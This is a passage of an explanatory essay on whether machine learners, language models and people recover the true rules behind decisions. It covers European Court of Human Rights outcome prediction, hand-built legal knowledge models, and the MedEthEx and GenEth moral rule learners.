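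| Network trained on the original text | 81.2 | 29.7% |
| Network trained without paragraph numbers | 82.7 | 31.5% |
| Network with all identified cues suppressed | 81.5 | 34.5% |

The first network matched the expert hardly more often than chance. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from its test cases, its outcome score fell from 81.2 to 51.2. But a network trained without the numbers did slightly better than the original, so other features of the text must have predicted the outcome just as well. The outcome score hardly depended on which of these features a network used, as with the overlapping reasons for refusing the welfare benefit.

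To find more cues, T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained simple decision trees on the words, removed the words the trees used, and repeated the process. Their expert then sorted the removed words by whether they were legally relevant. To suppress the irrelevant words, the length of the text and the identity of the accused state, they trained the network so that extra predictors, trained to recover these cues from its internal representation of the case, would fail. This improved the match with the expert, but only to 34.5 per cent. On the other versions of the task, the best match was 46 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for random paragraphs. The researchers suspect that the network began using other cues they hadn't found.

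More of the labels were wrong than this study suggests. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* reports that only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labelled as non-violations really were. Most of the others were inadmissible, and in some the Court had found a violation but used wording that the labelling procedure didn't recognise. A program trained on these labels could reproduce them accurately and still be wrong about how the Court decides cases.

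### Comparing a program's reasons with an expert's

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) had made the first comparison of this kind, also on 50 cases. Its best network matched a legal expert's choice of paragraphs 53.6 per cent of the time, against 35.1 per cent for random choice. But the network predicted which articles the applicants had invoked, not whether the Court found a violation, and recognising that a complaint is about torture is easier than deciding whether torture took place. Even on this easier task, the networks easily made errors, such as treating mentions of medical examinations as support for an allegation of ill-treatment when there was no concrete evidence of it.

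A rule learner's poor match with one expert's reasons proves little if experts disagree with one another. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcome of 40 cases and highlight the words that supported their predictions, separately for each article at issue. The experts' agreement averaged 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It fell to 0.09 for secondary complaints that the Court's database doesn't list, so some of the disagreement came from uncertainty about exactly what the applicant was alleging.

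On the same measure, the models' agreement with either expert was between 0.09 and 0.12. The two lawyers agreed too weakly for their judgments to be treated as correct answers, but their agreement gives a realistic standard, and the models reached less than half of it. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised their F1 score on outcomes from about 66 to 74 out of 100 but barely changed their agreement with the experts.

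Xu and colleagues also report that the experts agreed more about which words were relevant when they predicted different outcomes. However, the paper's description of how the researchers coded the predictions implies that the experts agreed more when they predicted the same outcome. If the reported result is right, the experts often picked the same facts and drew opposite conclusions from them, so highlighted words alone would not reveal a lawyer's reasons.

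The 2026 study that found the labelling errors had an expert judge the extracted passages instead of measuring overlap. Two methods picked out the parts of the facts that mattered most to a network's prediction in ten cases, all of them violations. The expert saw only these passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. The passages from one method failed both tests in nine cases, and those from the other failed both in seven. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates.

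The method that failed in seven cases had the best results on automatic tests of faithfulness, which measure how much of the network's confidence remains when it is given only the selected passages, and how much is lost when they are removed. Perhaps the network relied on legally meaningless fragments. But a network can also respond strangely to text with most of the words blanked out, and the automatic tests gave conflicting results about which method was better. The expert's verdict shows only that these explanations are useless to a lawyer, not that the network's reasons were bad.

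Language models avoid the problem of fragments because they write out their reasons in full. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent Article 10 cases. The Court approaches such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with free expression and whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three law students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's in 22 cases and rated each step out of 5.

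| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Correct outcomes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on how to reason | 82% | 3.95 |
| The four steps, described by an expert | 77% | 4.45 |
| Steps the model derived from the Court's own guide | 77% | 4.22 |
| Always answering "violation" | 77% | – |

Accuracy differed by at most one case between the sets of instructions. The expert's description improved the reasoning without producing more correct outcomes, and the correlation between the ratings and correct outcomes was only 0.08. Raina and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy is no substitute for assessing the reasoning. I agree, but the correlation is weak evidence for this, because the model got only four or five cases wrong under each set of instructions and most ratings were 4 or 5.

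In a more informative case, Turkish prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that this had a legal basis, partly because both sides agreed that it did. The model was never told about this agreement. The Court found the measure proportionate because staff could not reasonably check large quantities of loose paper for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 followed the right steps but missed this decisive practical point, which none of the steps mentions.

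### Legal knowledge built by hand

Collenette and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020 and wrote down the law on fair trials themselves. Their model is a tree with the verdict at the top and five issues below it, such as whether the case is admissible and whether the proceedings were fair and public. Each issue depends on more specific factors, and the tree ends in 35 questions for a user with legal training, such as whether the applicant has evidence of a breach. Every factor has explicit conditions for accepting or rejecting it, so the program can print every step from the answers to the verdict.

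In *Moser v. Austria*, for example, it reported that the Austrian court had held no public hearing and had not announced its judgment publicly, and that the two sides had not been on an equal footing. The proceedings were therefore not fair and public, so there was a violation. A lawyer could use or attack each of these statements, but could hardly do the same with a list of months.

The program gave the right outcome in all ten cases the researchers tried. They suggest that it is more accurate than Aletras and colleagues' model, which was right 79 per cent of the time, but concede that they need a larger test. Ten cases are too few, since a program with 79 per cent accuracy would get all ten right about once in every eleven attempts. The researchers also chose the cases to exercise different branches of the tree, and they answered the program's questions themselves from published judgments.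 This meant that people did most of the legal work, such as deciding whether a delay was unreasonable. The 2023 version matched the Court's decisions in 97 per cent of cases on the first pass, but it too relies on legally trained users to interpret the facts.

Correct outcomes can also hide mistakes in a handmade model. The published conditions, like the Convention, make a complaint inadmissible if the applicant suffered no significant disadvantage. But the printed explanation for *Moser* lists "The applicant suffered no disadvantage" and then declares the case admissible. In *Cardot v. France*, the only inadmissible case among the ten, the program reported that the applicant *had* suffered a disadvantage. Somebody had apparently attached the messages to the wrong results. All ten outcomes were still correct, so only a person who read the explanations would have noticed the mistake.

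Answering the questions for every new case takes time and expertise. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2022) therefore proposed a hybrid in which a program learns to recognise the factors in the text while the legal structure above them stays fixed. To train such a hybrid for *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, the same researchers (2023) had 27 final-year law students label 695 Article 6 cases with the issues and factors the Court had discussed. Agreement among the students was between 0.55 and 0.57 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

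That is more than twice the figure for Xu's two specialists, but the students had an easier task. They read the Court's reasoning and chose from a list of 23 items, whereas the specialists had to find the relevant words in the facts. Still, lawyers probably agree more when they choose from a fixed list of legal factors than when they mark a text freely.

The language models trained on these labels did best on the most common factors and remain weak on rare ones, as with the rare reasons for refusing the welfare benefit. With the hybrid, an evaluator can at least measure how well the program recognises each factor. But the hybrid can still misread the facts, as the pipeline did with stories about benefit claimants.

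### Stated law and actual behaviour

Bench-Capon co-wrote all four of these studies of Article 6. He and his colleagues argue for hand-built knowledge, and their argument would apply even to a program that predicted every current case correctly. A single landmark judgment could change the law, and thousands of the program's training cases might then be misleading. Someone would have to find and remove them, or wait for enough new cases to accumulate. In a hand-built model, a lawyer could change the affected factor the same day.

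Past decisions also differ in authority. Fewer than 2 per cent of UK judgments appear in the law reports each year, mostly those of the higher courts, because later courts must follow them. A learning program typically gives a routine decision the same weight as a leading one. If past judges were biased, the program may learn their bias too, and without an explanation nobody would notice. Finally, someone who wants to appeal has no reasoning to challenge if a decision rests on how often certain words appeared in earlier judgments.

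This is a convincing case against using predictors to decide claims or advise on the law. It is less convincing if the aim is to find out how a court behaves. Researchers have studied how courts and judges vote since at least the 1950s, as *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) notes, and most of that work doesn't try to model legal reasoning. If judges treated some governments more leniently than others, a predictor might reveal it, but a model built from the judges' published reasons never could, because none of its questions would be about which government was involved.

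Whether to keep a cue depends on which of the two aims the researcher has. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suppressed the identity of the accused state because it should not affect the outcome. A researcher looking for favouritism would have to keep it. But a network's use of the state's name would not prove favouritism, since applicants bring certain complaints mainly against a few governments. The researcher would need to compare similar complaints against different states, ideally using documents written before the decision, because later documents might reveal more about how court staff write than about how judges decide.

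### Testing a model when only part of the rule is known

An evaluator who knows only part of the law can still test a model in four ways. The easiest is to check whether the model applies requirements that nobody disputes. For example, a defendant who doesn't understand the language of the trial must have an interpreter. The evaluator can take cases in which the Court found no violation and change the facts so that the defendant clearly had no interpreter. Like the dedicated tests on the welfare benefit, this test can prove that a model has missed the requirement but can't reveal conditions that the evaluator didn't think of. For vague requirements, such as trial "within a reasonable time", it works only at the extremes, because nobody knows exactly where the limit lies.

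Matched pairs can also test whether a model relies on details that should not matter. The evaluator writes two versions of a case that differ in one respect and compares the predictions. T.Y.S.S and colleagues did something similar when they inserted the word "represented" into the facts of violation cases, and the networks' predictions flipped. Because everything else stays the same, the edit must have caused the change, so matched pairs give better evidence of what a model uses than highlighted passages do.

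Edited cases don't show what the Court would have done, because it never decided them. Some edits also change more than they appear to. For example, replacing one country with another may remove a known, legally relevant history of prison overcrowding. And if two facts matter only in combination, like distance and patient type in the welfare benefit, changing one in a single case may give a misleading result. The evaluator should therefore repeat each edit in cases that differ in other ways.

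Expert review can reveal problems that the evaluator didn't anticipate. At least two experts should predict the outcome and mark their reasons before they see the judgment or the model's answer. In the 2026 study of extracted passages, the expert who marked the reasons used for comparison already knew that the Court had found a violation, and could easily have picked out whatever supported that result. The experts should then rate passages from the model, from another lawyer and from a random selection without knowing which is which. The evaluator can then compare the model's ratings with what a lawyer achieves and what a model could get by luck.

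Language models can't yet safely replace the experts. In the study by Raina and colleagues, three language models agreed with one another much more than the students did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). Even human experts can establish only that a model's stated or highlighted reasons are legally acceptable. They can't tell from reading the reasons whether the model or the judges used them.

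The evaluator should also test the model on later years, or on another court that applies similar law, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. A sharp fall shows that the model relied on something that didn't last, as the Article 6 predictor did when its score dropped from 80 to 59 per cent. The cause could be a change in the law, in the mix of complaints or in the way staff write up the facts. Comparing only complaints of the same type from both periods would help rule out a change in the mix. A stable score doesn't prove that the model's reasons are sound, because it may rely on stock phrases that court staff keep using for years.

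## Moral decisions, where no answer key exists

Judges at the European Court of Human Rights all start from the same text, even if they disagree about what Article 10 requires. Moral questions have no agreed text, and philosophers disagree about whether any rule determines the answers. If none does, a program that learns from moral decisions has no true rule to recover.

### Whether there is a rule to find

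Utilitarians think a short rule determines which action is right. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the right action is the one likely to produce the most happiness, after subtracting unhappiness and counting everyone equally. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, turned this theory into a program that multiplies each person's pleasure or displeasure by its probability and adds up the results. But they don't accept the theory, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

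Anderson and colleagues prefer the view of the philosopher W.D. Ross, who listed seven duties, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each duty is binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross gave no method beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. Anderson and colleagues think a program can learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

Particularists think there is no such method. The philosopher Marcello Guarini explains that Jonathan Dancy, their best-known defender, believes moral questions have right answers but that we don't need principles to find them. The same fact can matter in different ways in different cases. In one of Guarini's examples, careful planning makes it worse when a bank robber kills, but may make killing in a defensive war less bad, because it helps keep the killing within the laws of war. *A particularistic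 moral mind* (Marrone, 2021), which criticises the theory, notes that for Dancy a moral person is not someone who has moral principles.

Guarini looks for a position in between. "Killing is wrong" could be a total standard, which makes every killing wrong regardless of the circumstances. It could also be a contributory standard, under which killing always counts against an action but something else, such as self-defence, can outweigh it.

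This dispute is about what makes actions right, not what produces a particular person's moral judgements. Someone could judge by a simple rule even if Dancy is correct about ethics, and the rule could be a bad one. A program trained on people's judgements can at best recover the rule behind them.

### Learning from four patients

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, made the main attempt to learn moral principles with a rule learner. Their first system, MedEthEx, deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the doctor must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

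The three relevant duties are to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from –2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program received four cases. The table lists the scores in the same order as the duties above.

| Patient's refusal | Accept | Try again | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection, refused because of long-standing religious beliefs | –2, –2, +2 | +2, +2, –1 | accept |
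| Medicine to ease the symptoms of a passing virus, refused because of a false rumour | 0, –1, +1 | 0, +1, –1 | accept |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, refused by a patient who has convinced himself he has no cancer | –1, –1, +1 | +1, +1, –1 | try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, refused because of depression | 0, –2, +1 | 0, +2, –1 | try again |

The program subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. For the antibiotic this gives –4, –4 and +3, so autonomy outweighed both other duties. Swapping the two actions turns each case into a negative example. Inductive logic programming then finds clauses that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones:

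```
Action 1 is preferable to action 2 if:
   autonomy ≥ 3
or harm ≥ –1  and  benefit ≥ –3  and  autonomy ≥ –1
or harm ≥ 1   and  autonomy ≥ –2
or benefit ≥ 3  and  autonomy ≥ –2
```

Each number is the minimum by which action 1 must outscore action 2 on that duty, and a negative number allows action 1 to score lower. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit.

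A weighted sum with positive weights could not have produced these answers. In the chemotherapy case, two points each of harm and benefit outweigh two points of autonomy, so the weight of autonomy must be less than the other two weights combined. But in the antibiotic case, three points of autonomy outweigh four points each of harm and benefit, so the weight of autonomy must be more than the other two combined.

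The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of preventable harm, three levels of benefit and two levels of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues report that the principle learned from four of them also covers the other 14. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the four answers already settle 16 of the 18 cases if we assume only that higher stakes never weaken the case for trying again. In the other two, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would cause harm, but would not affect the patient's quality of life.

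One of these two cases matters for the paper's main philosophical claim, that the learned principle supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. The training cases fit an equal-weight rule just as well. Under that rule, the doctor adds the levels of harm and benefit (0, 1 or 2 each) and challenges a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the total is at least 2. The two rules differ only when there is some preventable harm and no benefit at stake, for example when a patient believes a false rumour and refuses an injection that would prevent a few days of fever. The doctor would try again under the learned principle but accept the refusal under the equal-weight rule.

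The program chose the first rule because it selects clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The paper counts the program's answer to the fever-type case as correct, so the ethicists may well have agreed with it. If so, the support for Ross comes from the ethicists' judgement and not from anything the program discovered in the four training cases.

### GenEth and the driver's car

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Its successor, *GenEth*, builds the list during a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested it in four domains, including assisted driving, where the question is whether the car should take control from the driver. The last column gives the right action's advantage in preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people.

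| Situation | Right action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave control | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | 0, 2, –2, 0, 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave control | 0, 0, 2, –2, 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a bale of hay with another car close behind | take control | 1, 0, –2, 0, 4 |
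| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit without any excuse | take control | 0, 0, –2, 4, 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | take control | 0, 0, –2, 0, 2 |

GenEth learns in three steps:

1. It starts with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other.
2. It raises the minimum scores until the principle no longer covers any negative example.
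3. If a positive example is now left out, it adds another clause and raises that clause's minimums in the same way. It repeats this until every positive example is covered.

After the first case, the principle only requires that an action not score much worse on autonomy. The second case, in which the car should override the driver, adds a clause about staying in lane. After all six, the principle is:

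```
Action 1 is preferable to action 2 if:
   lane ≥ 1
or collision ≥ 1
or harm prevention ≥ 1
or speed limit ≥ 1  and  harm prevention ≥ –1
or lane ≥ –1  and  autonomy ≥ –1  and  speed limit ≥ –1  and  harm prevention ≥ –1
```

The fourth clause is sensible, but the first is not. The fourth prevents speeding unless preventing it would put someone at risk, as on the way to hospital. To see the problem with the first, suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would mean steering back into the lane. Under the first clause, taking control is preferable because the car would stay in its lane. Under the third, leaving the driver in control is preferable because nobody would be hurt. GenEth would treat the two actions as equal, as it does whenever each is preferable to the other.

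None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and protecting people, so nothing restricted the first clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle doesn't cover every interaction and expect more cases to refine it. Anyone who reads the clause can see the problem, as with CN2's rule about people over 89.

A particularist would object to another part of the procedure. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, GenEth prompts the ethicist to find a difference between them, either a new feature or a finer scale for an old one. This is a reasonable way to find out what an ethicist cares about, but with enough new features, a principle can be made to fit any finite set of decisions. So finding one doesn't show that the ethicist was following it, or that ethics has principles at all.

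### Agreement with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson had no ground-truth rule, so they used agreement among ethicists instead. They argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and that ethicists are likely to agree in the areas where machines will work. To test GenEth, they asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about the four domains. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent, and on every question a majority agreed with it.

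One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. 60 per cent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. Agreement on these shows that other ethicists accept the training answers, but it is little evidence of how well the principle extends to new cases.

The ethicists did not assess the principle, so even perfect agreement with them would concern only the answers. To illustrate how much such agreement can hide, the table shows how many of the 18 medical cases other rules would get right, with the MedEthEx principle taken as the ground truth.

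| Rule for challenging a refusal | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Never | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| If it is not fully autonomous | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| If it is not fully autonomous and would cause harm | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| If it is not fully autonomous and harm and benefit total at least 2 | 17 of 18 (94%) |

An ethicist who cared only about autonomy would agree with the learned principle in 89 per cent of cases, and one who gave no weight to doing good would agree in 94 per cent. So people with different moral views can agree with the principle in most cases, just as a rule can score highly on type A claims while missing conditions. It would be more informative to ask ethicists about the few cases where the rival rules differ, and then show them the clauses and ask whether they agree.

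The scores also contain much of the moral judgement. Someone has to decide whether a refusal based on religious belief is fully autonomous while one based on depression is not, and MedEthEx receives that decision as a number. Even if its principle were exactly right, MedEthEx could still give bad advice to a doctor who scored the patient wrongly.

### Guarini's neural network

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Guarini examined this idea with a network that classifies cases of killing and allowing someone to die. The network receives each case one phrase at a time, with phrases for who acted, what they did, to whom, and with what motive or result. It has 24 hidden nodes, and another 24 nodes that store the hidden nodes' previous values so that earlier phrases can affect its output. Guarini trained it to output 1 for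 permissible actions and –1 for impermissible ones.

He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Some resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. The training set included four cases of letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, labeled permissible, and four of killing someone for the same reason, labeled impermissible. The network correctly classified all 66 test cases of these two kinds.

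Guarini then looked for the reasons behind these classifications. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the output was "permissible". He also treated the values of the 24 hidden nodes for each case as a point in space, and measured how far one case of killing to escape a burden was from the other cases. That case was closer to the permissible cases, although the network classified it as impermissible.

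He concludes that killing counted against an action and escape from a burden counted in its favour, and that the balance between them changed at the output. On this reading, the network had learned contributory standards that nobody had given it. He argues that this fits the results better than the view that "killing to escape a burden" worked as an indivisible reason.

This is a good argument against that extreme view, but it applies only to this network. Guarini had trained it to classify cases while they were still being presented, which may have taught it something about fragments such as "Jack kills Jill". The cases also combined only a few motives and consequences, so the training did little to teach the network the kind of variation Dancy has in mind. It would be useful to test the analysis on two new networks, one trained on answers from a known set of contributory standards and the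 other on answers in which the same consideration counts for an action in some cases and against it in others. If the analysis couldn't distinguish these networks, it couldn't settle the dispute about the original one.

### People learning invented rules

People often make moral distinctions that nobody explicitly taught them. Most think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. Some researchers infer that humans are born with a moral grammar. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) suggests that children could learn such distinctions from a few examples. A child scolded more harshly for taking a friend's cookie than for refusing to share may infer that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

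This explanation relies on the size principle, which favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples. If someone applies a new word to three Dalmatians, it probably means "Dalmatian", because three random dogs would be unlikely to share a breed. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues applied the same reasoning to moral rules. In their experiments, after a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, people inferred that the rule prohibited causing it but not allowing it. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on the work, people extended a rule to omissions only if the training examples included some.

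The rules people have already learned also influence how they interpret a new one. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, first taught people three rules of the same kind. People whose rules prohibited allowing an outcome were more likely to think that the next rule did too, so the examples alone did not determine what they learned.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, measured the size principle more precisely. They showed 480 adults an island with two groups of inhabitants. About a third of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. Four wearers from one group were marked as breaking a rule, and participants had to say who else was breaking it.

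If the rule applied to everyone and the four were chosen at random, the chance that all four would come from a group making up 20 per cent of the island is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. If the rule applied only to that group, the chance would be 1. The last column below uses this calculation to give the probability that the rule applies to everyone, assuming both rules were equally likely at first.

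| Size of the group shown breaking the rule | People who applied the rule to an outsider | People who stated a rule for everyone | Calculated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 50% | 29% |
| 100% | 71% | 78% | 50% |

People responded to group size in the right direction, but they applied the rule to everyone much more readily than the calculation supported. Partington and colleagues report the same bias. On average, the rules people stated closely matched their decisions. But the island had no true rule to recover, because the four examples fitted both possibilities.

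Other experiments examine what people assume when the rules don't mention a case. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm with exactly two rules for mice. If the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, people rated visiting the green barn as not permissible (1.9 out of 6). If the rules prohibited visits to the red and yellow barns, the rating was 5.7. People applied a default, as HeRO did when it decided whether to grant or refuse a benefit with facts missing. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) found that people were less inclined to assume an action was allowed if it might be harmful.

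The closest human counterpart to the welfare-benefit test is *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), because its experimenters set the rule for right answers. Participants had to save one of two groups of hostages, shown as figures inside the dots of two dice. Both groups had the same number of people. For some participants, the right answer was always the die with fewer dots, and for others it was the die with more. Participants received feedback on 30 choices, then made 20 more without it.

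Participants learned quickly. In the first experiment, people learning the "fewer dots" rule chose correctly 94 per cent of the time during training and 97 per cent afterwards. But the die with fewer dots also had more people in each dot, so, as in the library problem, we can't tell from their choices which of the two rules they had learned.

In a second experiment, one group of hostages was made larger than the other after training. People who had learned to choose more dots saved the larger group in 66 per cent of choices when it was on the die with fewer dots. The study emphasises that people gave up the learned rule when it conflicted with saving more lives. But people who had received no feedback saved the larger group 89 per cent of the time, so the arbitrary rule still influenced choices considerably. The better people had learned the rule, the less often they saved the larger group.

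### A moral version of the welfare-benefit test

Researchers could run a moral version of Bench-Capon's experiment by inventing a moral code and generating decisions from it. The MedEthEx principle would be a good start, because all 18 combinations have a known answer. Writers who did not know the answers could turn each combination into many different stories, so that the wording would not reveal the outcome. Test sets could then isolate each duty. For example, if a refusal is not fully autonomous and causes no harm, the answer depends only on how much the patient would benefit. A learner that ignored benefit would get every case of severe loss wrong.

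Testing particularism would require two more codes. In one, a consideration would count for or against a decision depending on another fact, as distance does in the welfare benefit. In the other, the answers would come from a long list with no short rule behind it. If a method still produced a simple principle from that list, finding one with the same method in real moral judgements would be poor evidence that people follow it.

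Such a test matters more for language models than for other learners, because their training text already contains many moral verdicts and arguments. A model could repeat these without using them to decide. In the medical dilemma, a model that always mentioned both harm and benefit might still follow the rule that ignores benefit, and it would be right in 17 of 18 cases. Changing only the benefit would expose this, regardless of the model's stated reasons.

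The invented code would also have to differ from ordinary morality, or the model could answer from what it had already learned. But if the code required something seriously harmful, the model might reject it, as many participants did when their rule would have led to deaths. An experimenter who saw only the answers could mistake that refusal for a failure to learn. Codes about harmless matters, such as which barns mice may visit, would avoid this problem but be less like morality.

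Even if a learner recovered every condition of such a code, that would not show that it could recognise harm or autonomy in an unfamiliar situation, where nobody had decided in advance what the story contained. It also would not show whether people's real moral judgements come from a code, because the learner would have been trained on judgements that were generated from one.

Recovering a rule would not show that the learner understood its purpose. *Learning social rules* gives the example of a law that lets men vote but not women. A good learner would recover this restriction from a few cases. But someone who asked what purpose voting rights serve would find no reason to exclude women, and could conclude that the law should change.
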